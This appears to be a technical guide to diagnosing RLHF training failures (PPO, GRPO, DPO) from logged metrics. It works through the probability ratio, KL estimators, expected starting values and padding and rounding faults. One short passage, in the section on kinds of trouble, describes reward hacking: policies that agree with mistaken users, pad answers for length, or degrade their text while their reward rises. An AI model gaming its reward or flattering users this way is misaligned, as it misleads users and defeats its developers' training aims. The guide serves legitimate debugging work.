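# Diagnosing RLHF Training Failures from Metrics and Samples

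## What an RLHF training step computes and logs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes the usual three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the fine-tuned model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

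That last stage can finish without an error message and still make the model worse. The program may have trained on the wrong tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), attached the reward to the wrong place, or scored text differently from how it sampled it. In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert ranks silent mistakes like these above errors in the mathematics as the hardest bugs. The evidence for them is in the numbers that the program logs and the text that the model writes, and interpreting either requires knowing what a training step computes.

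### One step in order

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy (the language model under training) writes one or more responses to each. A response, with the data stored alongside it, is a rollout.
2. The reward model reads each prompt together with its response and returns one number, the score.
3. The program passes the same text through the policy and through a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. For every response token it records a log-probability under each model: the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, measured in nats.
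4. From the scores the program forms advantages. An advantage states how much better a token or response did than expected, and its sign decides whether the update makes the token more likely or less.
5. The program computes a loss from the advantages and log-probabilities, and the optimiser changes the policy's weights, often several times on the same batch.
6. The updated policy writes the next batch.

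Computing the log-probabilities requires a position shift of one place. A language model's output at each position is its prediction for the next token, so Lambert's code drops the last output and the first token before pairing outputs with tokens. Without this shift, the program still runs, but it pairs every prediction with the wrong token.

Large runs split the loop between two engines. A sampler built for fast inference generates the responses, and a trainer computes the gradients and must send its new weights to the sampler after each update. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) counts this transfer as a hidden seventh stage and warns that you can't tell from the loss if the sampler is still running on old weights. The book is about reinforcement learning with programmatic rewards, where a program checks the answer instead of a reward model, but the warning also applies to RLHF because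 only the scoring differs.

### From a score to a loss

The simplest loss for this purpose is the policy-gradient loss. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it is

$$L_{\text{PG}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current weights $\theta$ and $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. Lowering this loss raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

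Sampling is slow, so most programs take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first of them, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, corrects for this with the probability ratio, the current policy's probability of a token divided by the probability stored at rollout time:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \exp\left(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{old}}\right)$$

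$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. The minimum makes this limit one-sided. According to the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook, the gradient vanishes only when the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above 1.2, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 0.8. A token whose probability has moved in the direction opposite to the one its advantage favors keeps its full gradient, however far it has moved. The clip fraction, a standard metric, is the share of tokens for which the limit takes effect, so it can be smaller than the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clip range.

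PPO needs an advantage for every token, while the reward model returns one score for the whole response. Two additions close the gap. One is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which turns the single score $R$ into a row of per-token rewards:

$$r_t = -\beta\,\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right), \quad \text{plus } R \text{ at the last token}$$

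Summing the bracketed expression over each response and averaging over many responses gives an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. "KL to the reference" is this estimate, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In PPO, the program computes the penalty at rollout, before the gradient steps, and keeps it fixed until the next batch.

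The other addition is a value model, a further network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Writing $V_t$ for that prediction, PPO compares it with what happened one token later and adds up the surprises with decaying weights:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Huang and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Because the reward enters through this sum, a score attached to the wrong position changes the advantages of many tokens.

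Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response has as its advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_R$ is their standard deviation. Every token of the response shares this advantage. Take four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, an example of Verma's. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, and anyone who checks these figures in code will probably get ±0.87.) If all four rewards agree, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Verma treats this as a chief hazard of right-or-wrong rewards. A reward model that returns decimals will rarely produce an exact tie, but it can produce a near-tie,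 and dividing by a tiny standard deviation then blows up differences of a few hundredths into advantages of ordinary size.

GRPO also usually puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, rather than in the reward. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this changes the gradient. The KL estimate acts as a fixed coefficient when it is in the reward, but the gradient flows through it when it is in the loss, where a formula that estimates the KL well does not necessarily push the weights in the right direction. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models used a controller to adjust the penalty's strength, $\beta$, and keep the KL near a target, whereas current practice favours a small constant, or no KL term in many reasoning recipes with programmatic rewards. When a controller adjusts $\beta$, a flat KL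 curve proves little by itself, since $\beta$ may be climbing steeply to keep it flat.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the variant that skips the loop. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, each a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

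where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. There are no rollouts, no separate reward model and no clip fraction to watch, though the masks and the position shift remain and can go wrong in the same way. The loss rewards only the gap between the two responses. In the DPO runs of Huang and colleagues, the quantities $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ generally fell for preferred and rejected responses alike, so the model was making even the preferred text less probable than it had been at the start.

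### What the program stores and what it recomputes

Between the rollout and the last gradient step on a batch, the program works from a set of stored arrays. For $B$ responses, with every sequence brought to a common length $L$ by filler tokens (padding), Lambert's inventory for PPO comes to this:

| Tensor | Size | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ids | B × L | frozen at rollout | all computations |
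| Completion mask | B × L | frozen at rollout | marks the response tokens that count in the loss |
| Old log-probabilities | B × L | frozen at rollout | denominator of the ratio |
| Reference log-probabilities | B × L | frozen at rollout | KL penalty |
| Rewards | B, or B × L | frozen at rollout | advantages |
| Old value predictions | B × L | frozen at rollout | advantages, limit on the value model's updates |
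| Current log-probabilities | B × L | recomputed at every gradient step | numerator of the ratio, source of the gradient |
| Current value predictions | B × L | recomputed at every gradient step | value loss |

GRPO needs neither of the value rows. The completion mask is one for each response token and zero for prompt and padding tokens. In the source code of verl, an open-source training library, the mask is also zero after the end token, the special token a model generates to end its reply.

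The ratio divides a token's probability under the current policy by the probability stored when the token was sampled. Lambert lists a silent bug in which the program uses stored log-probabilities where it should recompute them. The ratio then stays near 1 and the clip never acts, so the run looks unusually stable even though the bug is harming training.

Old and reference log-probabilities are also easy to confuse because they are identical at the start of a run. They differ after the first update because each new rollout replaces the old log-probabilities with those of a newer policy, while the reference model never changes. The ratio therefore measures how far the policy has moved since the last rollout, and the KL to the reference measures how far it has moved since the start of the run.

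### Three tokens before and after an update

A small example from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) shows the arithmetic. The study reimplemented OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code and matched its learning curves. In the example, the prompt is the single token "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". The first column of numbers gives the log-probabilities under the default weights of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. The second gives values that one gradient update might produce.

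| Token | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.718 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.958 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | 1.887 |

Each difference is the new log-probability minus the stored one, and each ratio is $e$ raised to that difference. The probability of "Would" rose from about 2.1% to 3.9%, which gives the ratio of 1.887. The differences add up to 0.261, with a mean of 0.087. Since this is the first update of a run, the policy before it is both the old policy and the reference model, so the same three differences are used for the ratio and the KL. Later in a run, the ratio and the KL would need separate columns of differences.

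The figures are an extreme illustration. When the same engineers measured the original OpenAI program after two epochs of training, the largest ratio they recorded was 1.23.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, two of the three tokens have probability ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping applies only to "would" if the response has a positive advantage and only to the comma if the advantage is negative, so the clip fraction is one third in either case.

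The post gives the KL penalty the wrong sign. It multiplies the differences by $\beta$ and adds them to the score of 0.4, so the last token receives $0.4 + 0.6351\beta$. Taken literally, this rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. Lambert's code subtracts the penalty (`rewards - beta * per_token_kl`), as does the reward formula in the later paper by Huang and colleagues. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value they use, the three rewards should be 0.0166, 0.0021 and 0.3682, for a total of 0.387. The sign as printed in the post gives 0.413. That difference would be lost in the noise of a single batch, but over thousands of updates the wrong sign would push the policy further and further from the reference model. One logged step is enough to check a real run, because the total reward must be lower than the reward model's score whenever the KL to the reference is positive.

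Training libraries use their own names for these quantities. The names below come from *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the PPO program in its TRL library. The values in the first three rows assume that the updated policy generates the same three tokens again at the next rollout.

| Logged name | Meaning | Three-token value | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| objective/scores | reward model's score | 0.4 | next rollout |
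| objective/kl | KL to the reference, summed over the response | 0.261 | next rollout |
| objective/rlhf_reward | score minus the KL penalty | 0.387 | next rollout |
| val/ratio | mean probability ratio | 1.188 | next pass over this batch |
| policy/clipfrac_avg | clip fraction | 0.333 | next pass over this batch |

policy/approxkl_avg measures the distance between consecutive versions of the policy, not the KL to the reference, despite the similar name.

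Some programs sum the KL over a response, and others average it per token. The two readings differ by a factor of the response's length. In the example here, the sum is 0.261 and the average is 0.087. Huang and colleagues logged sums of around 50 and 85 in two runs that went wrong. Their responses had at most 53 tokens, so the averages were at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. A rule of thumb such as "worry above 10" can't be applied without knowing which convention produced the curve.

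### Why the loss says little

The policy loss in reinforcement learning can rise even when an update works as intended, so it can't be read like a supervised loss, where a fall is a good sign. Suppose the response was good and each of the three tokens has an advantage of +1. Before the update, all the ratios are 1 and the PPO loss is −1. After it, the clipped terms are 0.718, 0.958 and 1.2, so the loss rises to −0.959. But the product of the three ratios before clipping is 1.30, which means the whole response became 30% more likely, as it should with a positive advantage.

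Programs commonly normalise the advantages to have a mean of zero. On the first pass over a batch, the policy loss is minus the mean advantage, so it is at or near zero however good the policy is.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up tutorial, argues that in policy gradient training the "loss function means nothing" as a measure of performance. A supervised loss measures performance on a fixed dataset. In policy gradient training, the policy generates its own data, and the loss is designed only to have the right gradient at the current weights. After one update it no longer tracks performance, so the policy can get much worse while the loss on the old batch falls.

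Hugging Face's documentation, however, describes the average policy loss as an indication of how well the policy is performing, and Lambert's monitoring table lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy. The tutorial's claim is better supported because it follows from the formula, whereas the other two sources give no argument. A policy loss that diverges or turns into "not a number" is still a useful warning sign. The value loss, by contrast, is an ordinary prediction error, so Lambert is right to expect it to fall.

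Hugging Face's documentation instead names the total reward, objective/rlhf_reward, as the metric that should keep going up. That is the better curve to watch, but a rise can show only that the optimiser is succeeding at the objective it was given.

### Three kinds of trouble

An implementation fault is code that computes something other than the intended formula. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a case in TRL's version of GRPO, where one wrong line replaced the per-token ratio with a sequence average during a correction to the KL term. The gradients were wrong throughout the affected runs while the training loss went down, and nobody noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with the DeepSeek-V3 specification. Changing the learning rate cannot fix such a fault. In many implementation faults, a mask, reward or prediction is one or more positions away from its token. Here,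 "alignment bug" means this kind of token misalignment, not a mismatch between a model's goals and those of its developers.

With an unstable setting, the code is right but the updates are too large or too noisy. The Hugging Face engineers found a subtle example in Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam divides each step by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, which PyTorch and TensorFlow add at different points in the calculation. Both versions are correct, but with Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999, a constant of 0.00001 is in effect about thirty times smaller in PyTorch on the first step, so early updates are larger. After two epochs, the clip fraction was 2.0% with PyTorch's Adam against 0.46% in OpenAI's original, and the largest ratio was 1.81 against 1.23. A TensorFlow-style Adam written in PyTorch lowered these to 0.52% and 1.25. Final performance on the smallest GPT-2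 was about the same either way, but on the largest the KL spiked, reaching 17.5 in one run. An engineer looking only at the KL curve could not tell this problem from a penalty with the wrong sign.

A policy can also correctly optimise a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives two common forms of this in RLHF, agreeing with users who are mistaken and padding answers because the reward model favours length. The two runs with KL sums of around 50 and 85 are further examples. They used billion-parameter models and reached a higher total reward than their sister runs, but a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. That judge is not a neutral measure, since the billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs to begin with. The samples confirm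 the failure, however, because the policy had started writing whole sentences without spaces between the words. Huang and colleagues remark that nothing was wrong with these runs from the standpoint of optimisation, and a search through the training code for a bug would have found none.

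## Metric values that are known before training starts

Before the first optimiser step, the current policy, the policy that generated the first rollouts and the reference model are normally identical copies of one network. The value of any metric that compares two of them can therefore be calculated in advance, regardless of the prompts or the reward model. An engineer can check these values on the first batch, within minutes, before training updates legitimately change them.

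### The first minibatch

On the first minibatch (the part of a batch used for one gradient step), the policy has not been updated yet, so the probability ratio is 1 for every response token and the clip fraction is 0. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, both models assign each token the same log probability. The KL to the reference is then 0, so the penalty is 0 and the total reward equals the reward model's score. For the three tokens ", he would", Huang and colleagues give log-probability differences of 0, 0 and 0 at this point. A run that resumes from a half-trained checkpoint against the original reference should start with a KL above 0.

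At the first step of DPO, both log-ratios in the loss are 0. The margin, which is the difference between the two terms inside $\sigma$, is therefore also 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or 0.693, regardless of $\beta$ or response length. A first loss of 0.60 would need a margin of about 0.2, which with $\beta = 0.1$ is a gap of 2 nats between the log-ratios. Rounding errors are unlikely to add up to that across a batch, but a reference model from the wrong checkpoint could easily produce it.

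Whitening, the common normalisation of advantages, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the mean must be 0 and the standard deviation 1 on every batch, including the first. Lambert's code computes both statistics over response tokens only and then sets the advantages at all other positions to 0, and verl's advantage function also takes the response mask as an argument. If the logging code includes all positions, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is too low. For example, if half the positions are padding, it is 0.71 even though the advantages were normalised correctly.

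Some starting values depend on how the program initializes its other models. OpenAI's original code sets the weights of the value model's output layer to zero, so every value prediction on the first rollout is 0. The KL penalty is also 0, so with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the unwhitened advantage of a token $k$ places before the last one is $0.95^k R$, where $R$ is the score. In a 24-token response, the first token's advantage is 31% of the score. Comparing the computed advantages with this formula is a useful check because they depend on where the program put the reward. The check doesn't apply to programs that initialize the value model from the reward model, a convention that Lambert traces to InstructGPT.

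OpenAI's code also rescales the reward model so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model. The first batch of scores should therefore average about 0. But the code replaces the score with −1 when a response has no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. If 30% of responses fail that test, the mean should be about −0.3.

| Metric | Expected value | Typical deviation | Likely cause |
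|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio, each token | 1 | values on both sides of 1 | dropout left on, temperature applied in only one pass, or old log-probabilities from a separate inference engine |
| Clip fraction | 0 | above 0 | same causes, with ratios outside 0.8–1.2 |
| KL to the reference | 0 | clearly different from 0 | reference from another checkpoint, or loaded by different code |
| Total reward minus score | 0 | different from 0 | KL not 0, or another penalty in the reward |
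| DPO loss | 0.693 | for example 0.60 or 0.80 | reference not a copy of the policy |
| DPO margin | 0 | same sign on most pairs | reference not a copy of the policy |
| Whitened advantages, mean over response tokens | 0 | constant offset | statistics that include prompt or padding positions |
| Loss per token on human-written text | well below uniform guessing | above uniform guessing | wrongly loaded weights, wrong tokenizer, or missing position shift |

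Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network on each pass, so two passes through the same weights give different log-probabilities. OpenAI's code disables dropout for policy training.

A sampler divides the model's raw outputs, called logits, by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the more likely tokens. The program has to apply the same division when it computes log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left this step out in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

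### Why a mean ratio of 1 proves little

Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The program samples at temperature 0.7, which changes these to about 0.958 and 0.042, and stores the matching log-probabilities. It then mistakenly computes the current log-probabilities at temperature 1. The ratios are 0.94 for the common token and 2.41 for the rare one, which is far outside the clip range. But the rare token is sampled so seldom that the average ratio is still 1.

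The same happens with any two distributions. When the tokens come from the distribution in the denominator, the expected ratio is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 1$$

Hugging Face advises TRL users to check that val/ratio, the mean ratio, stays around 1.0, and treats values like 2.0, 1000 or 0.1 as signs of drastic updates. This check can catch problems, but the code may still have bugs when the mean is 1.0. The ratio's minimum, maximum and variance are much more sensitive. TRL logs the variance as val/ratio_var.

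The first line of a log usually doesn't show the first minibatch alone. TRL averages the clip fraction over policy updates, so with several updates per batch, the first logged value includes minibatches processed after the weights changed and can correctly be above 0. An engineer can see the exact starting values by printing the metrics before the first optimiser step, or by doing a short run with the learning rate set to 0, where the ratios and the KL must keep their starting values throughout.

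Rounding can make measured values differ slightly from the exact ones. Many programs use bf16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart, so if two passes round a log-probability near −5 differently, the ratio can be off by about 3%. The gaps grow with magnitude. In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-2 produces logits around −111, where the gap is 0.5. Lambert's code converts logits to 32 bits before computing log-probabilities, but this can't restore digits already lost in the model's own arithmetic.

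### Sums, means and padding

A metric value that looks impossible may just be in a different unit. Hugging Face's documentation describes TRL's `objective/entropy` as a "mean token-level entropy proxy", but the formula it gives is `(-logprobs).sum(1).mean()`, which sums the negative log-probabilities over each response and then averages over responses. For the three tokens in ", he would", it gives 3.32 + 5.00 + 3.87 = 12.19 nats, or 4.06 per token. A 53-token response with the same average would give 215.

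Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token, and Lambert lists a crash to 0 as a sign that the policy has collapsed onto a few outputs. TRL's objective/entropy is a sum over the tokens in a response, so it also falls when responses get shorter and rises when they get longer. TRL's other entropy metric, policy/entropy_avg, is computed from the full distribution at each position, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. At the start of a run, dividing objective/entropy by policy/entropy_avg should give roughly the mean response length.

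If it doesn't, padding is a likely reason. The documented formula has no mask, so the result depends on what the program stores at padded positions. Zeros would not change the sum. Log-probabilities of the padding tokens would raise it, and less probable tokens would raise it more. A placeholder of 1 would subtract one nat per padded position, so a batch of short responses could show a negative entropy. The code that fills the log-probability array will show whether padding is the cause. Multiplying the array by the completion mask, recomputing the metric and comparing the two values will also show this.

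The loss also changes with the way a program averages it. Lambert gives two responses with these token losses:

- five tokens: 1, 1, 1, 1, 10
- ten tokens: nine of 1, then 10

| Averaging | Loss | Weight of each token, short response | Weight of each token, long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per response, then over responses | 2.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mean over all tokens | 2.20 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
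| Sum divided by a fixed length of 10, then mean over responses | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The losses come from Lambert. His weights for the first and last rows are twice those shown here because he doesn't divide by the two responses in the batch, so they aren't comparable with his middle row. The loss differs by 42% between the first and last methods although the model is the same. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, averages over all tokens by default, which gives long responses more weight, and offers a mean per response as an option.

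In GRPO, the policy loss can correctly start at 0 or at another value, depending on how the program averages it. For example, two responses to one prompt might have advantages of +1 and −1 and lengths of 10 and 30 tokens, respectively. If the program averages per response, the advantages cancel and the first policy loss is 0. If it averages over all tokens, the mean advantage is (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5 and the loss is 0.5.

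The gradient can be nonzero when the loss is 0, because the positive and negative advantages act on different tokens. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user mistook a loss of 0 for a failure. Someone replied that the KL in the logs was rising steadily, from about 0.0004 to 0.0006, so the model was training. With $\beta = 0.05$, a KL of 0.0006 adds only 0.00003 to the loss, which rounds to zero in a log with four decimal places.

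### A starting loss worse than guessing

Algebra can't give an exact starting value for some metrics, but they still have a known bound. A model that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$ on any text, or about 12.2 nats for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A pretrained model should do far better on ordinary text, so a starting loss above $\ln V$ is strong evidence of a fault.

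*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking training code, reports such a case from supervised training. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose layers each contain 32 parallel sub-networks called experts. While loading a compressed checkpoint, the program transposed one weight matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. The matrices were square, so no dimension check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48.

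At a loss of 1.48 nats, the correct token has a typical probability of 23%. At 17.08, it is about one in 26 million. Uniform guessing would give a loss that high only with a vocabulary of about 26 million tokens, so the exact vocabulary size hardly matters here. The damaged model did worse than uniform guessing because it gave high probabilities to the wrong tokens.

The loss still fell during training, so an engineer who looked only at the shape of the curve would have thought the run was healthy. The run also passed Amazon's whole-run checks, which tested for stability but not for the value of the loss. Reading the conversion code revealed the fault, and comparing one training step with an independent implementation confirmed it.

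The same fault would be harder to see in RLHF. If the policy and the reference model both load through the faulty code, they are identical, so the ratios are still 1 and the KL is still 0. The policy may also give a high probability to the nonsense it generates. Detecting the fault therefore requires computing the loss on text that the policy did not write, such as the human responses from supervised fine-tuning.

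### When the ratio stays at 1

If a program takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always 1, because the policy being updated is the same one that generated the batch. Clipping then has no effect, and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient. Hugging Face's quick-start command for PPO sets one pass and one minibatch per batch, and according to the forum thread, TRL's GRPO also uses each batch once by default. Lambert's monitoring table lists a clip fraction of 0% as unhealthy and 5–30% as healthy. He calls the ranges illustrative, and the lower limit makes sense only for runs that take more than one gradient step per batch. This includes runs that split each batch into minibatches, since the policy has already changed by the second minibatch.

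Where a program does take several steps, a ratio stuck at 1 is suspicious, and the KL to the reference helps to find the reason. One possibility is Lambert's stale log-probabilities. If the program uses the stored values as the current ones, the policy loss has no gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and the KL stays at 0. The program may still run without complaint because the value loss supplies a gradient. (If the value model shares layers with the policy, that gradient will also shift the policy and its KL a little.)

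The opposite mistake is to overwrite the old log-probabilities before every step. The ratio is again 1, but now the gradient is intact and the KL rises as the policy learns. Clipping no longer limits the updates, because the ratio compares each policy only with itself.

Rounding can also erase weight updates. In another supervised run that Wen and colleagues examined, AdamW, a variant of Adam, updated bf16 weights directly at a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

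This happens because neighbouring bf16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the new value is much closer to the old number than to the next one and rounds back to it. At this learning rate, a full step can change only weights smaller than about 0.002. Small steps don't accumulate either, because the program discards the remainder each time, so the weight is still unchanged after a thousand equal steps.

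RLHF is at least as exposed to this. Lambert gives typical PPO learning rates as 0.000001 to 0.000005, so the rate in Amazon's example is at the top of that range. At 0.000003, which Hugging Face uses in its PPO examples, the weights have to be smaller than about 0.001.

Since some weights still move, an RLHF run with this fault would probably show ratios slightly off 1 and a KL that rises slowly, much like a run with a low learning rate. The direct test is to save a few weight matrices, take one step at the full learning rate and count the entries that changed. Many schedules start near 0, so the first steps change little even in a correct run. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimiser prevents small updates from being lost to rounding.

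### The first updates compared with a trusted run

An engineer needs figures from a program that is known to work to judge how far the first updates should move the policy, because algebra does not determine this. Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's original program, along with its metrics for the first two epochs (passes over the data), and then trained their own version on the same recordings. Because both programs used the same text and rewards, differences in sampling could not explain a difference in the metrics.

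The comparison shows how the difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's Adam appears in the logs:

| Metric after two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Mean ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 | 1.004 |
| Variance of the ratio | 0.00077 | 0.00537 | 0.00079 |
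| Smallest ratio | 0.740 | 0.401 | 0.730 |
| Largest ratio | 1.227 | 1.812 | 1.250 |
| Mean change in log-probability | 0.0047 | 0.0081 | 0.0041 |
| Variance of that change | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

PyTorch's Adam made the approximate KL about 6 times larger and the clip fraction about 4.4 times larger. The mean ratio barely moved, although one token became 1.8 times as likely and another lost 60% of its probability. A TensorFlow-style version of Adam brought every metric back close to its original value, which is good evidence that the optimiser caused the differences.

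The approximate KL in this table is half the mean squared change in log-probability. For OpenAI's program, $(0.00072 + 0.0047^2)/2$ gives 0.00037, and the same calculation matches the approximate KL in the other two columns. A reader with a similar log can use this calculation to check which formula a program uses.

The gap between the two optimisers closes as training continues. The small constant in PyTorch's Adam is effectively $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ times TensorFlow's, where $t$ is the step number and $\beta_2$ is Adam's decay rate. With the usual $\beta_2$, this factor reaches 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. But a large early change also affects later training. The mean change in log-probability was 1.7 times larger with PyTorch's Adam, and Huang and colleagues point out that this would make the KL penalty 1.7 times larger at the next rollout.

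The effect was stronger in GPT-2 XL than in the smaller GPT-2. In the larger model, the reward model's scores spiked along with the KL, especially in a task that rewarded positive sentiment. The multiples of 6 and 4.4 come from a single recorded comparison and needn't hold for other models, but they show how much two correct optimisers can differ on the same data. Lambert's "healthy" range would also have been misleading here, since every clip fraction in the table is below 5%, including the original program's.

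### Consistent but wrong

The starting values of the ratio, the KL and the DPO loss can show whether two computations agree, but not whether both are right. If the function that computes log-probabilities leaves out the position shift, and the program uses this function for the old, current and reference values, each prediction is paired with the same wrong token in all three computations. The ratio is still 1, the clip fraction and the KL are still 0, the DPO loss is still 0.693 and the whitened advantages still have mean 0.

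Other faults go undetected for similar reasons. If the temperature is missing from every forward pass, the error cancels out. The sign of the KL penalty makes no difference while the KL is 0. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in DPO leaves the first loss at 0.693, but training then pushes the model towards the responses people rejected.

Catching the missing shift requires comparing the log-probabilities with a quantity that the error affects differently, such as entropy. When a policy samples its own text, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens should match the average entropy of the distributions they came from. Without the shift, the average negative log-probability is far higher than the entropy. This comparison doesn't catch transposed weights, because both figures then come from the same damaged model.

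Every ratio in the run starts at 1 even if the program omits the shift between logits and tokens, so detecting this error requires log-probabilities from outside the program. Huang and colleagues give convenient ones for ", he would" after the prompt "usually". An engineer can run the training program's own function on those four tokens, including the prompt, with GPT-2's published weights and compare the results. If the shift is missing, the numbers will differ.

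## Negative and runaway KL readings

The KL divergence between two distributions is never negative, yet training logs often show negative values because they record an estimate from the tokens the policy sampled. A slightly negative estimate may be noise, but a very negative one means that the program drew the tokens from a different distribution than the one it used to score them.

### Three estimators on three tokens

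An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so programs use formulas that need only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three of them, k1, k2 and k3. With $d = \log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for one sampled token, they are

$$k_1 = d, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-d} - 1 + d$$

The KL is by definition the average of k1 over tokens from the policy. k3 adds $e^{-d} - 1$ to k1, where $e^{-d}$ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. This ratio averages 1 over the policy's own tokens, so the added term leaves the mean unchanged, but it keeps every k3 reading at or above zero. k2 is an approximation that is good only while the two models are close.

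For the tokens ", he would", again assuming that the updated policy generates them, the readings are:

| Estimator | , | he | would | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 | 0.261 | 0.087 |
| k2 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.202 | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| k3 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.227 | 0.076 |

The k1 reading for the comma is negative because the update made the comma less likely than it is under the reference model. k1 is negative for any such token, so the reading is not a fault.

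Schulman compared the estimators on ten million draws from normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k2 was 25% off on average, while k3 was still unbiased. Hugging Face's PPO program uses k1 by default and offers k3 as an option.

### How negative a reading can be by chance

In Schulman's two tests, the standard deviation of k1 is $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. If the same holds for tokens, the true KL is about $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{KL}/2}$ standard errors above zero for a batch of $N$ tokens. A batch of 64 responses with 53 tokens each has 3,392 tokens. If the true KL is 0.001 nats per token, it is 1.3 standard errors above zero, so the average k1 is negative in roughly one batch in ten. At 0.01 nats per token, it is 4.1 standard errors above zero, and a negative average should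 almost never occur.

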